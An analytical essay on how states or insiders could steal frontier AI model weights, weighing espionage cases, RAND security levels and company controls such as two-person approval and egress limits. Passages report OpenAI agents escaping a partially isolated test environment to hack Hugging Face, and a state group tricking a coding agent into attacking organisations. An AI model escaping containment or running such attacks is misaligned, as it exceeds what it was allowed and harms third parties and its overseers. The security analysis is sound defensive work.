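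Xu travelled to Belgium on 1 April 2018 to collect them, and Belgian police arrested him and a colleague at the FBI's request. He was carrying $7,000 in envelopes, blank memory cards and an empty hard drive. Investigators also found photographs of Zheng and his family. A jury convicted Xu in 2021, and he got 20 years in prison. The trial judge estimated the loss he had intended to cause GE at about $50 million, assuming a Chinese competitor would have taken 1% of the business for one year.

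Xu was a trained officer with false names, expense money and a panel of engineers. He and his colleagues worked on one GE employee for about a year, and after the FBI stepped in they got only what it let them have. Ding took 1,255 documents in about the same time with a notes app. The comparison is a little unfair, since the public mostly hears about spies whose operations go wrong, but it is a counterexample to the idea that a state can always do what an employee did, only better. Xu failed to get an insider to work for him, a step Ding could skip because he was already an employee.

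### Recruits who never open the secret

The Jiangsu branch apparently had more success when it combined recruits with hackers. In 2018 prosecutors charged two other officers, Zha Rong and Chai Meng, along with several hackers and two employees of a French aerospace company. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal*, they spent more than five years trying to steal the technology behind an airliner engine while a Chinese state-owned company was developing a comparable one. Citing the indictment, the security news site Dark Reading reported that the hackers infiltrated 13 companies.

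The two employees worked in the French company's office in Suzhou, Jiangsu. Prosecutors alleged that one of them, Tian Xi, infected a company computer with malware in January 2014 on an officer's instructions. The other, Gu Gen, was the office's head of IT and security. When foreign law enforcement alerted the company to the malware a month later, Gu warned the conspirators, who had an incriminating internet domain deleted the same day.

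These charges are allegations. But prosecutors also presented evidence at Xu's trial that he recruited insiders at a French engine maker's facility in China and directed one to plant malware. The Justice Department dated that instruction to 2013, which fits an infection in January 2014.

Tian and Gu could help the hackers without permission to open an engine design. Tian needed a computer on the right network, and Gu needed to be someone the company would tell about an intrusion. Ding could steal Google's secrets only because he had access to them, so counting the people with access to a secret is a sensible way to count possible thieves like him. But it undercounts the people a state could use. Dean's estimate that about 1,000 people at a leading company could reach the weights leaves out colleagues who can't reach them but could let hackers in or tell them when to hide.

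Xu's branch also placed an agent, though in the US Army rather than a company. Xu registered Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago, as an overseas agent in January 2014. Ji enlisted in May 2016 and planned to get American citizenship and a top-secret clearance. A jury convicted him in 2022.

More than two years passed between his registration and his enlistment, which would be too slow for stealing an algorithmic insight that loses its value within a few weeks. But a service that places an agent in an AI company doesn't have to decide in advance what to steal. The agent can take whatever is current once they have access, whereas an employee leaving for another job usually has one chance to steal.

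The drawback of using so many people is that some of them have their own plans. Prosecutors alleged that one of the Jiangsu hackers gave a friend some of the operation's malware, and that the friend used it to attack a San Diego technology company.

### State-linked hackers and AI companies

There is much less public evidence about attempts on AI companies than about the theft of jet engine technology. Most of it concerns phishing, in which deceptive messages trick people into giving up a password or opening a malicious file.

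In May 2024, the security firm Proofpoint described an attack on a small group of AI experts at an unnamed American company. The attackers posed as a user having trouble with an AI tool and attached malware, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024). The malware was nearly identical to some that other hackers had used against people in Central and East Asia, which suggests but doesn't prove that a state was responsible. That October, Fortune (2024) reported a China-linked phishing attempt on OpenAI's employees.

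In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a more ambitious operation with a different target. The company said a Chinese state-sponsored group had deceived its coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations by presenting the work as defensive security testing. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and the group got into a small number of its targets. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the group's use of a commercial product, which isn't the same as stealing from the company that makes it. The same is true of the distillation by Chinese companies that American agencies warned about in September 2026 (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

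In June 2026 the security firm CrowdStrike attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies to hackers linked to China. According to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026), the hackers appeared to be after technology, intellectual property and access to the companies' customers, and AI capabilities were likely targets. CrowdStrike was less cautious in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2026), accusing the hackers of stealing AI capabilities that they could not build fast enough themselves. The 58% covers technology companies in general, so it doesn't measure how often anyone attacked a frontier AI company or what they got.

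Another Proofpoint finding, from October 2026, concerns hackers who used Anthropic's name but did not target its systems. In February, a group that the firm calls TA419 and considers aligned with China impersonated a senior Anthropic employee and asked an AI policy analyst at an American think tank for comments on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's model. From July, the group posed as former government officials and invited experts to join a panel that did not exist. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group targeted fewer than ten people. Proofpoint concluded that the hackers wanted to know how the US makes AI policy, not to steal technology.

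These disclosures are decent evidence that state-linked hackers are interested in AI and will approach people who work on it. None describes hackers reaching a frontier company's weights or training methods.

Two newspaper reports of 4 December 2026 bear more directly on what a state could do. The New York Times reported that suspected Chinese hackers had used an AI-powered tool called Artex to breach several American government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. The Financial Times reported that frontier AI companies were at or just below RAND's level 3. Reuters said it could not confirm either report in an article carried by The Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*.

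If the report about the CIA and FBI is right, it is better evidence than Ding's theft that a state could break into an AI company. The attackers worked for a state, they presumably started outside the agencies, and the agencies had every reason to defend themselves well. But the report does not show whether hackers who got into an AI company's network could reach the weights and send them out.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that the two companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already acknowledged in an August risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. A company's admission about its own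 defences is stronger evidence than an inference from what an engineer took from Google.

### Who benefits and who gives the orders

Describing a theft as "for China" can mean that a Chinese company would benefit, that the Chinese state would benefit, or that the state directed it. The theft is a state operation only if the state directed it.

In November 2026 an American jury convicted Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, of conspiring to steal trade secrets, according to the Associated Press report reposted in Slashdot's *Huawei Is Guilty of Conspiracy To Steal Trade Secrets* (2026). The verdict concerns a company, and companies have their own reasons to want a competitor's secrets. A Chinese company, like an American one, can act on those reasons without a government order.

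Evidence that a state would benefit from a theft ties the theft more closely to that state, but such evidence can exist even if no one in government asked for the theft. Xiaorong You copied the formulas for a drinks-can coating from Coca-Cola while secretly planning a company in China, and received business grants from the Chinese government. Justia's *United States v. You* (2023) records her conviction for economic espionage. Xiaoqing Zheng, a GE Power engineer who had no role in the Xu case, took turbine secrets and sought partnerships and funding from Chinese government bodies for his own businesses. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit economic espionage, according to Midpage's *United States v. Zheng* (2024).

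In both cases the employee had a business plan and sought state money. A government that gives generous grants to technology companies will sometimes fund a thief, whether or not any official knows where the technology came from. Such grants encourage theft, and they may matter more in total than a few intelligence officers. But an employee who hopes for a grant is still an amateur, working without a false passport, malware or an accomplice in the security department.

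A state-owned company can also be close enough to the state to face an espionage charge without counting as part of it. Prosecutors alleged that Chinese officials wanted a better way to make the white pigment titanium dioxide and enlisted Walter Liew, a California engineer, to get DuPont's process. Liew had contracts worth about $28 million with the state-owned Pangang Group. Prosecutors charged Pangang itself with economic espionage, but when it claimed immunity as an arm of the Chinese state, an appeals court ruled that state ownership and control were not enough, according to *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, an account by the law firm Sidley.

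The Chinese government can probably make a Chinese company hand over whatever it has, which is a good reason to worry about where stolen secrets end up. But if Ding had reached Beijing with his files and an official had then demanded them, the state would have gained Google's designs through an employee's theft, without showing that it could steal them itself.

Criminal cases often end without establishing the link to a state. The government dropped its case against Pangang in July 2026, a week into the trial, without explanation, although a jury had convicted Liew in 2014. In 2024 a judge acquitted the state-owned chipmaker Fujian Jinhua in a case about secrets from the American company Micron, as Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024) reported. Ding was acquitted on the espionage counts in August 2026.

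None of these outcomes rules out a link. Prosecutors have to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt, the best evidence is often in China, and intelligence services try to hide their role. Xu's case was unusual because he left China with his phones. Investigators found documents and messages about his intelligence work on the phones, even though someone remotely wiped one of them shortly after his arrest. If he had stayed in Nanjing, prosecutors would have had a much harder time showing who he was.

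If investigators fail to prove that a state service directed a theft, that is some evidence that it didn't. Suppose we start with a 20% chance that a service directed a particular theft. If investigators fail to find proof in 60% of directed thefts and in all undirected ones, the failure lowers that chance to about 13%. For Ding the drop should probably be larger, because investigators had his private messages, and because he pitched to investors and looked for state-owned customers, which an agent of the state would have had less need to do.

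### When an employee's theft is evidence about a state operation

A state operation that uses an insider has to succeed at several stages, and the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each:

P(success) = P(gets an insider) × P(insider copies the material) × P(material reaches the state)

Each probability assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded. An employee's theft is evidence about the middle stage if the recruit would have the same access and want the same kind of material. Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than a thousand internal documents in 2022 and 2023 without the company noticing at the time. Working for Xu instead of himself shouldn't much change an engineer's chance of doing the same.

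Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a service has a 30% chance of getting a suitable insider and an 80% chance of getting copied material home. Someone who gave the insider a 50% chance of copying the documents would estimate the operation's overall chance of success at 12%. If Ding's theft led them to raise the chance of copying to 90%, the overall estimate would rise to about 22%. More thefts like his could not raise it above 24%, because they provide no evidence about recruitment or delivery.

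Evidence about recruitment has to come from cases like Xu's, which concern other industries. Ding's case provides no evidence about delivery either, because prosecutors never showed that he passed the files to anyone. A state service can also hack in without an insider, in which case an employee's theft is relevant only if the hackers take over an account like the employee's.

Ding's success at copying documents should barely change the middle figure for weights. Only a case in which an employee copied weights, or got several terabytes of other data out of the same kind of server, would change it much.

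A few years without a known theft by an employee would also be weak evidence that the weights were safe from a government. RAND's security level 3 should stop an insider with limited resources but not a standard operation by a leading state. If AI companies finish reaching that level, thefts like Ding's should become rare, but a state that can pair a recruit with a team of hackers may still be able to steal the weights.

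## Which protections each kind of theft would test

A theft tests a protection only if the thief had to get past it. Ding got past software that monitored file copying. He didn't need a colleague's permission to open documents, and he didn't have to send terabytes through a capped connection, so his case can't show how well those controls work.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list the controls that a company would need to protect its algorithmic insights at each security level, which gives a rough idea of how demanding each control is. The ones that matter most here are:

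| Level | Controls added at this level |
|---|---|
| 2 | Exit procedures for departing staff, security training, sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it |
| 3 | Data loss prevention, clipboard and screen-capture controls, behaviour monitoring, screening of new hires, a ban on removable drives |
| 4 | Networks with no outside connection, two-person access to the most sensitive insights, strict rules on foreign travel, independent checks on hardware |
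| 5 | Staff with a security clearance or an equivalent check, no remote work on insights, separate supply chains for separate projects |

Most of the controls that might have stopped Ding are at level 3, while isolated networks and cleared staff come at levels 4 and 5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company could probably reach level 3 and still operate much like an ordinary business. Levels 4 and 5 would change how its staff work, travel and talk to each other, and might require government help. Ding's theft is good evidence that Google was below level 3 for the documents he took, at least in 2022 and 2023, but it is almost no evidence about the controls at level 4.

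### Watching what people copy and open

Data loss prevention software blocks or reports the copying of confidential files. Ding's theft was a fair test of Google's software, which missed nearly everything he took, partly because copying and pasting removed the details it checked for.

Clipboard controls restrict copying from one program and pasting into another. It is unclear whether Google had any on Ding's laptop, but if it did, they didn't stop him. Level 4 adds a stronger measure called file tainting, in which the operating system marks data from a sensitive file and keeps the mark when a program copies the data. This should catch text pasted into a notes app, but not photographs of the screen, which prosecutors say the engineers in the Iran case used to take some of their material.

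Copies of weights should be easier to spot than Ding's notes were, if the company keeps the weights in a few places and researchers don't routinely copy them between servers. Clipboard controls hardly matter for files that large.

Behaviour monitoring looks for people who act unusually, for instance by opening files unrelated to their work. It depends on access logs. Google's logs were good enough to convict Ding but did not alert anyone in time. When one batch of uploads finally looked suspicious, an investigator accepted Ding's explanation and closed the case.

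OpenAI made a similar mistake in 2026 while testing AI agents. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity by the agents, and the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). About two weeks later, the agents broke into another company's systems.

At both companies, the software issued a warning and the people who received it underestimated it. The same could happen with a warning about weights. Ding had no help from the people who received the warnings, but a state might recruit one of them, as prosecutors allege Chinese officers did with Gu Gen, the head of IT and security at a French company's office.

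### Rules on travel, outside work and leaving

Rules about outside work depend heavily on employees' honesty. Google's investigator asked Ding whether he had another job, and Ding said no. David Zheng, the GE engineer whom Xu tried to recruit, didn't tell his employer about the invitation to speak in China.

A company can check some of what its employees say. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would allow remote work only from approved places and require staff to report certain relationships. They would also make staff take holidays and rotate duties, so that a colleague who takes over might notice something odd. Google could have checked where Ding was, but nobody acted on the mismatch between the locations of his badge and his laptop.

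Exit procedures come much earlier, at level 2, and Google's record on them is mixed. It acted quickly on the tip about Ding's presentation, but until then it had let him keep his network access even though he had resigned.

Travel rules would matter more against a recruited insider than against an employee like Ding, because an intelligence service may prefer to meet its recruits abroad. They also protect employees who don't intend to help. Xu's colleagues copied the computers that visiting engineers left in their hotel rooms, so a company might reasonably forbid staff to take work laptops to some countries. Travel rules would do little against hackers who never meet an employee.

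### Two-person approval for access to weights

Ding could open Google's documents by himself. If a company requires two-person approval, nobody can get access to the weights without someone else's consent.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one version of this control. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is the company's own standard, separate from RAND's level 3. Employees who need access to the weights must identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires after a limited period.

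Requiring a second person to approve access to the weights should stop an employee who has no good reason to touch them. It is less useful against a recruited researcher who works with the weights every day, because the approver may never see what the researcher does with that access, so the company also needs to limit copying.

The rule's protection also depends on how the approver is chosen. If five of 1,000 people with access are leaking secrets, as Dean guessed, a leaker with a randomly chosen approver has about a 0.4% chance of getting another leaker. If the leaker can pick the approver, and the same service has recruited both, the rule gives no protection. A hacker would have to take over two employees' accounts instead of one, or break the approval system itself.

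*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of what a company would need to meet RAND's top security level, sets out stricter rules. It would require two authorised people to be present at all times in the areas that house the protected network, and at least one person from the most thoroughly vetted group to take part in any operation on the weights.

### Limits on outgoing data

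An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a network in a given time, would not have stopped Ding's tiny uploads but could slow the theft of model weights.

When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it described its egress limits as "preliminary". According to its report *Activating ASL-3 protections*, Anthropic expected to eventually lower them enough to make it very difficult to steal a model before anyone noticed. Setting the limits had already helped by forcing Anthropic to find out how data was leaving its systems.

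Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if hackers control the company's computers undetected. They acknowledge that this works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. A popular product might not meet that condition. A service that wrote a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, would send out about 4 terabytes of text daily, as much data as the illustrative model with 2 trillion parameters contains. A cap high enough for that traffic would let a thief take the model in a day if customers' answers stopped, or more slowly by hiding the weights among the answers. The company could spread the traffic over many data centres, which would allow a lower cap at each.

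The draft standard avoids much of this problem because it mainly concerns models that do AI research inside a company, which send far less text to the public. It also suggests removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending out its answers.

The draft also requires encrypted physical media for transfers above the cap, so the company would have to guard those media as carefully as the network.

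### Isolated networks

An air-gapped network, which has no outside connection, protects weights against a thief who works entirely over the internet. None of the employee cases tested this protection. Ding's laptop was online because he needed internet access.

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking ability escaped an environment that should have kept them off the internet. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI (2026) had described the environment as "highly isolated", though it was not completely cut off.

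The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI did not report that any of its model weights had left the company. The Record reported that Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts.

The incident is better evidence about network isolation than any employee's theft is, but it did not test an air gap. The attackers were also already running inside OpenAI's systems when it began, whereas a state's hackers would first have to get in. Outside scrutiny has been limited because OpenAI asked the two research groups that reviewed the agents' behaviour to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

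Even a real air gap does not guarantee protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include digital access to air-gapped networks among their 44 routes for theft, and an insider may already have access to the isolated network. Thiergart and colleagues therefore propose a second barrier inside that network. They would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where computers run only code that the company has tested and approved. Researchers could not write and run code there interactively. This would remove much of the freedom that makes a researcher with access to the weights dangerous, but it would probably also make researchers a good deal less productive.

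### Checks on hardware and suppliers

A state could also reach the weights through a company that supplies the developer with software, chips or servers. The employee cases provide no evidence about this route, since Ding used equipment that worked as Google intended.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that attackers of every grade could exploit the open-source software on which most AI development depends. They rated tampering with hardware as much harder for the two weakest grades, because it takes physical access or connections to manufacturers. A state has a large advantage over a lone employee in this area.

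Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacturing could bypass every other protection. They want AI chips that keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chip, and that detect physical tampering. They think current chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor for part of their protection. New security features take years to design into a chip, so a company that wants them by 2028 has to talk to its suppliers well before then.

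### Vetting staff

Screening new employees is a level 3 control for insights, but it might not have caught Ding. He joined Google more than a year before he began talking to a recruiter, and screening at hiring can't detect a plan that the person hasn't made yet.

Vetting is more likely to catch a candidate whom a state service has already recruited. But the service will prepare that candidate for vetting, and a private company can't check intelligence files as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting, the top two of which include interviews with the employee and referees. They also propose closer monitoring as access increases. They leave open whether any private scheme would be good enough for level 5 or whether the government would have to help.

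Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put security clearances, or an equivalent check, at level 5 but call them an imperfect defence against planted staff. At level 4 they rely mainly on compartments, which divide secrets so that no single insider can reach them all. Compartments protect research insights better than weights, because a company can divide insights among teams but has to assemble the whole model to run it.

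### What the public cases have tested

In the table below, "tested" means a public case shows how the control performed against that kind of theft. "Untested" means no such case is publicly known. "Unknown" means the control may have played a part, but the evidence doesn't show whether it did.

| Control | Thefts by employees | Theft of weights by a recruited insider | Remote theft of weights by a state |
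|---|---|---|---|
| File-copy monitoring | Tested: missed nearly all of Ding's uploads | Untested | Untested |
| Clipboard controls | Unknown: Google may not have had any | Untested, and of little use | Untested, and of little use |
| Access logs and behaviour monitoring | Tested: useful as evidence, poor as an alarm | Untested; a recruit in the security team could weaken them | Untested |
| Rules on travel, outside work and leaving | Tested: Ding evaded most of them | Untested | Untested, and mostly irrelevant |
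| Two-person approval | Untested | Untested; weaker if the insider has a good reason for access | Untested; hackers might need two accounts |
| Egress limits | Untested: documents are too small | Untested; a portable drive avoids them | Untested, but probably among the most useful |
| Isolated networks | Untested | Untested; the insider may already be inside | Untested by a state; OpenAI's own models escaped partial isolation |
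| Hardware and supplier checks | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Staff vetting | Unknown: it is unclear what checks Ding passed | Untested | Untested, unless the hackers need help inside |

The employee cases provide results for three of the nine controls, and those results are mostly bad. For both kinds of weight theft, every entry is "untested". This means that nobody can use the employee cases to predict how well the controls would work, not that the controls would fail.

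### What AI companies say about their own protection

In May 2025 Anthropic had more than 100 security controls for ASL-3 and 5.2% of its employees in security or related roles. It designed the controls to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and state-sponsored groups that don't single out a particular company. It explicitly excluded "sophisticated" insiders, "state-compromised" insiders and states that target Anthropic specifically from the attackers the controls were meant to stop.

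Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill, as anyone who has continuing access to the systems that process the weights or the ability to request temporary access. A "basic" insider has neither. Ding was allowed to open most of what he took. An employee who stole weights in the same way would therefore count as sophisticated, and Anthropic did not claim that ASL-3 would stop such an employee.

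Anthropic still did something to address the risk from people it left out of scope. Two-person approval applies to those who ask for access to the weights, and Anthropic said it would keep working on the insider threat. It also said it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so the protections had gaps even by their own standards.

Anthropic currently promises to maintain or improve these protections but does not promise to stop a state. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at RAND's level 4 for AI that can automate AI research or replace scarce experts in making new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic says it can't commit to following this recommendation alone. It argues that if careful developers paused to improve their protections, less careful ones would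 set the pace of AI development. It makes a stronger commitment for cases where it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

This argument has some merit, but it leaves a gap where the danger is greatest. Aschenbrenner thought that stealing weights would become really damaging once AI could do AI research, and at that stage the policy recommends level 4 but doesn't guarantee it. Anthropic does plan, for that stage, to collect records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. That might address the weakness in Google's monitoring, where the records existed but nobody looked at them in time.

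OpenAI announced new controls after the July incident, including tighter limits on access to weights. It said it was restricting outgoing connections from its research clusters to approved destinations and adding systems to detect attempts to take data out, including unusually large transfers. By late August it described much of this work as still under way, so the announcement is weak evidence about how well its weights are protected now.

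In the clean-up, OpenAI had locked down the weights of the family of research models involved by 23 July, but on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had only later identified. It also removed copies from the places where researchers had kept them. This supports RAND's warning about extra copies, since a company can't guard a copy it has lost track of.

The best public evidence of how Google's controls work in practice is probably still the testimony at Ding's trial, which concerned documents and is now about three years out of date. Google DeepMind's level 0 rating of its own weight security, which Aschenbrenner cited in 2024, is also too old to show much about its current controls.

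Security staff from these companies have helped to plan stronger protections. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief and former security chiefs of Google DeepMind and Google Cloud for contributing to the draft standard, though they don't necessarily endorse it. Companies would still have to build the protections it describes. The group behind the draft wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

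### Whether failing simple controls predicts failing harder ones

Someone could accept all this and still reply that a company that can't stop an engineer from copying documents into a notes app is unlikely to stop an intelligence service. A company that ignores one kind of warning may also ignore others.

Some of Google's failures could also help someone steal weights. An intern scanned Ding's badge for him, and nobody noticed. If the same thing could happen at a data centre door, an unauthorised person might reach a machine that holds the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want entrances with two sets of interlocking doors and more than one identity check, partly to prevent badge sharing. Google's habit of closing investigations too early would be just as harmful if the alert concerned weights.

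Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built each level for insights on top of the matching level for weights. To reach level 3 for insights, a company must meet level 3 for weights and then do more, so it can pass level 3 for weights but fail level 3 for insights.

A made-up example shows how much the reply adds. Suppose that one company in five is careless, and that a thief has to defeat two controls to steal the weights. Each control fails 80% of the time at a careless company and 10% of the time at a careful one. Before any news of a theft, the chance that both controls would fail at a given company is about 14%:

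0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.136

Suppose an employee steals documents from the company. If the probability of such a theft is 0.9 at careless companies and 0.7 at careful ones, the chance that both weight controls would fail rises only to about 16%. If the probability at careful companies is 0.3, the chance rises to 28%, about double the estimate before the theft. So the reply has some merit, but how much depends on how often careful companies also lose documents.

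The reply is most convincing for controls that depend on someone responding to a warning or questioning a colleague's request. It is less convincing for a hardware-enforced egress limit, which works even when nobody is paying attention, as long as the company has installed it and no unguarded copy of the weights exists elsewhere.

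## What the lack of a public weight-theft case shows

No frontier developer has publicly confirmed that anyone stole its weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of any model's weights as of December 2025. The danger may be exaggerated, since states have had years to steal a model and apparently haven't, or a competent intelligence service may have kept a theft secret. How much the lack of a public case shows depends on how likely a theft would be to become known.

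### Two later episodes

The finding is now a year old, and hackers have since come close to producing a counterexample. In October 2026 they twice breached Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. The material stolen or exposed included "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" from a limited number of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The Chinese technology site DoNews described the models as unfinished weights.

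If the hackers copied those files, someone has now stolen model weights and the victim has admitted it. But Fireworks hosts other companies' models and doesn't develop frontier models. One customer, Notion, used it to run open-weight models, so the unfinished models may well have been customers' adaptations of models that anyone can download. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that Fireworks' investigators blamed the first breach on a well-known criminal group that wanted money. Nobody has publicly tied either breach to a state.

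In *numbat*, an anonymous Hugging Face user called burner22 makes the much bigger claim that the files on offer are a nearly finished version of Anthropic's next large model, with about 14 trillion parameters in 7.72 terabytes. The uploader's evidence is that the name "numbat" appeared in a March 2026 leak of Anthropic's source code, and that the files are consistent with each other. But a careful hoaxer could have taken the name from the leaked code and made the files consistent.

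A better test would be to run the model and see whether it writes sensible text. That would require all 772 parts of the model and, by the uploader's estimate, about 85 of Amazon's AI chips just to hold the weights. The uploader has listed only the first part and promised the rest. Until someone runs this test or Anthropic confirms the claim, the upload shouldn't count as a theft.

### NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu

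Three older leaks did put real weights into the hands of people who weren't supposed to have them.

In October 2022 an unidentified hacker broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sells AI writing and image tools. The company's image models and source code soon appeared on file-sharing networks. This was a theft of closed weights by an outsider, so the finding that no such theft had been documented is too broad if taken literally. But NovelAI had built the image models on Stable Diffusion, which was already public, and had nothing like the security staff of Google or OpenAI. The hacker also gave the models away, which a state service would have had little reason to do.

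Meta's LLaMA was a more important model with even less protection. Meta announced it in February 2023 and let many approved researchers outside the company download the weights. About a week later, someone posted a link to them on the message board 4chan. Nobody had to break into Meta to get the weights, because Meta was relying on the people who already had them not to share them.

Miqu is the closest of the three to an insider theft. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model under that name on Hugging Face, and users noticed that it resembled models from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He said it was an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's openly available Llama 2 and distributed quite freely.

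The Miqu leak supports RAND's warning about copies held by other organisations, because the weights got out through a customer, not Mistral's own servers. It also shows that insiders sometimes take weights, not just documents. But the employee already had access to the file, and it was small. At five bits per parameter, 70 billion parameters come to about 44 gigabytes, roughly 1% of the illustrative 4-terabyte model. The leak is therefore poor evidence about the theft of a model that a company keeps on a few servers with a cap on outgoing data.

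We know about all three leaks because someone published the weights. A criminal who wants attention or a hobbyist who thinks models should be free will publish a model, but a state that steals one to use it has good reason to keep it secret. A record of published files would therefore miss the thefts that worry people most.

### Four explanations for the silence

There are four ways to explain why no state theft of frontier weights is publicly known:

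- no state has seriously tried
- states have tried and failed
- a state has succeeded without anyone noticing
- a company or government has discovered a theft and kept it secret

More than one may be true, since different states may have had different luck with different companies.

If no state had tried to steal model weights, we would expect state-linked hackers to go after other things and foreign developers to catch up in other ways. Much of the public record fits this. The hackers who impersonated an Anthropic employee in 2026 wanted to learn about American policy, and Chinese companies have put a lot of effort into distillation. It was also quite plausible in 2023 that no state had tried, since models were much less useful then. That is harder to believe now, because the top cyber powers can run so many operations each year that a government wouldn't have to rank a frontier model very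 high among its targets to make at least one attempt.

A company that stops an attempted theft should have evidence of it, such as odd logins, an interrupted transfer or an employee's account of a suspicious approach, and it might want to publish its success. But an attempt that fails early looks like any other failed attack. The China-linked group that sent phishing messages to OpenAI's staff in 2024 might have been after weights, emails or something else, and nobody can tell which from a blocked message. States could therefore have failed many times without anyone identifying an attempted weight theft. An attempt that got as far as copying the weights would be much easier to recognise, and more people inside the company would know about it.

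A successful theft that nobody noticed would produce no evidence at first, so a company could honestly report no evidence of theft after its weights had been stolen. Evidence might come later from a defector, from a copy offered for sale, or from an investigator who searched old logs after a tip, as Google's staff did in Ding's case. Fireworks shows how much a company's view of a breach can change in a month. According to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (Yang 杨, 2026), the company's first notice, on 9 October, reported no sign that model data had leaked. The notice of 9 November added the unfinished weights, though the company had suffered its second breach by then.

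If a foreign developer published stolen weights under a new name, the original owner could compare them with its own. The weights usually remain very similar even after further training, so this kind of theft is fairly easy to rule out. Releasing an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 would therefore be a poor way to hide stolen weights. The owner could not make this comparison if a state ran the stolen model only on its own closed network.

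If a company discovered a theft and kept it secret, outsiders might still notice rumours, hurried security work or delayed projects. Such secrecy is plausible, since the public learned of the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI from a newspaper, 15 months after the company's employees did. If weights were stolen, the government might also want the theft kept secret so that the thieves wouldn't find out how much it knew.

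In a case that superficially fits this pattern, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026 and said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it (Wright, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*).

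The delay is at most very weak evidence of a hidden theft, because a company that only feared a theft might also delay its next model. Anthropic had already acknowledged in August that its protections were insufficient against government-backed hackers, which is reason enough for a delay. The denial is also some evidence against a theft, because Anthropic had just sold shares to the public and investors could sue over a false statement.

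### Why prosecutions mostly catch employees

Criminal cases are the most detailed public source on stolen secrets, but they overrepresent theft by employees. For a trial, prosecutors need a defendant they can arrest and evidence a jury can follow, and they usually have both when the thief is an employee. Ding lived in California, used his own accounts and left messages that investigators could read. If he had flown to Beijing as planned, prosecutors could still have charged him, but they probably couldn't have tried him.

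A hacker working for a state service may never leave their country, and so may never stand trial. Xu Yanjun was tried only because he left China. American prosecutors sometimes charge people they can't arrest, as they did with the Jiangsu officers in 2018, but they first have to identify the hackers and decide that an indictment is worth revealing how they did it.

A public case also depends on the company discovering the theft and reporting it to the authorities. The company is less likely to discover the theft when a state keeps the files to itself, and it may not want to report it if that would frighten customers or investors.

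Prosecutions can undercount thefts by state hackers far more than thefts by employees. Suppose companies detect 60% of thefts by employees and prosecutors bring 80% of the detected thieves to trial, while for thefts by state hackers the figures are 20% and 5%. Out of 100 thefts of each kind, 48 employees and one state hacker would end up in court. These percentages are made up, but if the real ones are similar, we can infer almost nothing about the number of successful state thefts from the number of prosecuted employees.

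The same bias applies to weight theft. The first person tried for stealing a frontier model's weights will probably be an employee, even if a state stole them earlier.

### How far silence should lower a belief

Silence is still evidence, because some thefts would have become public. How strong it is depends on the share that would have stayed hidden. Call that share *h*. If nobody reports thefts that didn't happen, the probability of a theft after a period of silence is:

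P(theft | silence) = P(theft) × h ÷ (P(theft) × h + 1 − P(theft))

The share *h* is also the likelihood ratio for silence, since silence is certain if there was no theft.

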